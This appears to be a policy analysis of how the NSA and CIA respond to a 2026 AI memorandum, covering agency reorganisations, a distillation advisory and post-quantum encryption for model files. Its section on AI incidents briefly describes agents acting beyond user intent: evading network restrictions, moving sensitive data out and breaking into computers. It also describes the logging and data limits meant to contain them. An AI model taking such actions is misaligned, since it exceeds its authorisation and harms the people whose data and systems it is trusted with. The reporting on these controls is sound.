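The NSA had a part in most of the October tasks. The releases that NSA (2026) listed between 8 September and 4 November include the joint advisory on Chinese distillation and new guidance on AI incidents, but no baseline practices, testing methods or model exchange. The NSA may still have met the deadline, but companies and smaller agencies couldn't use work that stayed inside the government. The distillation advisory is the clearest public result, since sharing intelligence about threats was one of the tasks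 Trump suggested for the partnerships.

### The NSA and CIA reorganise

The NSA was reorganizing as these deadlines passed. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that the agency's director, General Joshua Rudd, told staff in early September that it would form five centres, for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. Unnamed sources said he allowed 30 days to make the changes and expected the centres to be fully working by January 2027. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, also expected work to begin in October.

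Matishak reports that the centres would replace the existing directorates, but Prensa Libre's *NSA prepara su mayor reestructuración interna en al menos una década* says it was unclear whether they would replace the old divisions or overlap with them. This matters for NSPM-11 because the NSA has to help both spread and protect models. If the AI centre takes on the exchanges while the cybersecurity centre sets the protections, the conflict between those duties could become a dispute between two chiefs, which may be healthy if someone above them settles it quickly.

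It was also unclear which part of the NSA would handle the partnerships with companies. The agency's website lists its AI security office under its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, and Matishak's sources didn't know what would become of that centre. Officials told him that Rudd expected the rapid changes to "break things" and that the agency would adjust as it went.

The CIA chose a clearer arrangement for suppliers. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the agency created an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of contact, and that the office has already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. A new supplier may not have to approach several parts of the agency, though its model still needs security approval. ExecutiveBiz presents both reorganisations as responses to Trump's memorandum. Matishak reports that the NSA's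 main aim was to get intelligence to the battlefield faster, so the memorandum was probably not the only cause.

### Guidance on AI incidents

On 20 October the NSA, NIST's AI centre, CISA and others published ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. In its announcement, NSA (2026) defined these incidents as AI agents taking significant real-world actions outside the user's intent. An agent might get around network restrictions, move sensitive data to another system or break into a computer.

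The guidance is about controlling a model's conduct, which is different from preventing theft. The two can overlap in an enclave, where an agent with access to secret files could send them outside, as an employee could. The agency would then have lost the files whether or not a spy was involved. Detailed logs and limits on outgoing data help in both cases.

NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term in its public instructions. The annex may use it, or the definition may be left over from an earlier draft. The October guidance gives agencies a practical starting point, which the NSA encourages but does not require them to follow.

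### Encryption for model files

On 2 December the NSA urged operators and suppliers of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Two days earlier Anthropic had disclosed a mathematical method that weakens the reasoning behind two of the government's chosen standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Anthropic said the method breaks neither standard in practice. The NSA, CISA and the national cyber director also saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

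Both standards matter to a model exchange. ML-KEM lets two sites agree on a secret key, which they can use to encrypt a model in transit. ML-DSA produces digital signatures, such as those on approved models. If someone could forge these signatures, every enclave might accept a tampered file as genuine.

CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Such collection mainly threatens secret records and models trained on them, since ordinary commercial models lose their value sooner.

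From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. The rule could delay an AI supplier whose equipment isn't ready, but waiving it could be worse for the secure computing sites in Trump's roadmap, because some parts may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists these parts, which include the hardware that checks whether a machine's basic software is genuine. The NSA also wants buyers to leave enough memory and processing power for future algorithms, and to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately.

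Otto reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice to organisations with sensitive data or critical systems. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, recommended "a measured approach" and better general security for most other users. Australia's cyber agency had joined the NSA and CISA in November to publish questions that buyers can ask suppliers about their readiness. An agency could add those questions to its checks on AI suppliers before signing a contract, while it can still choose another supplier.
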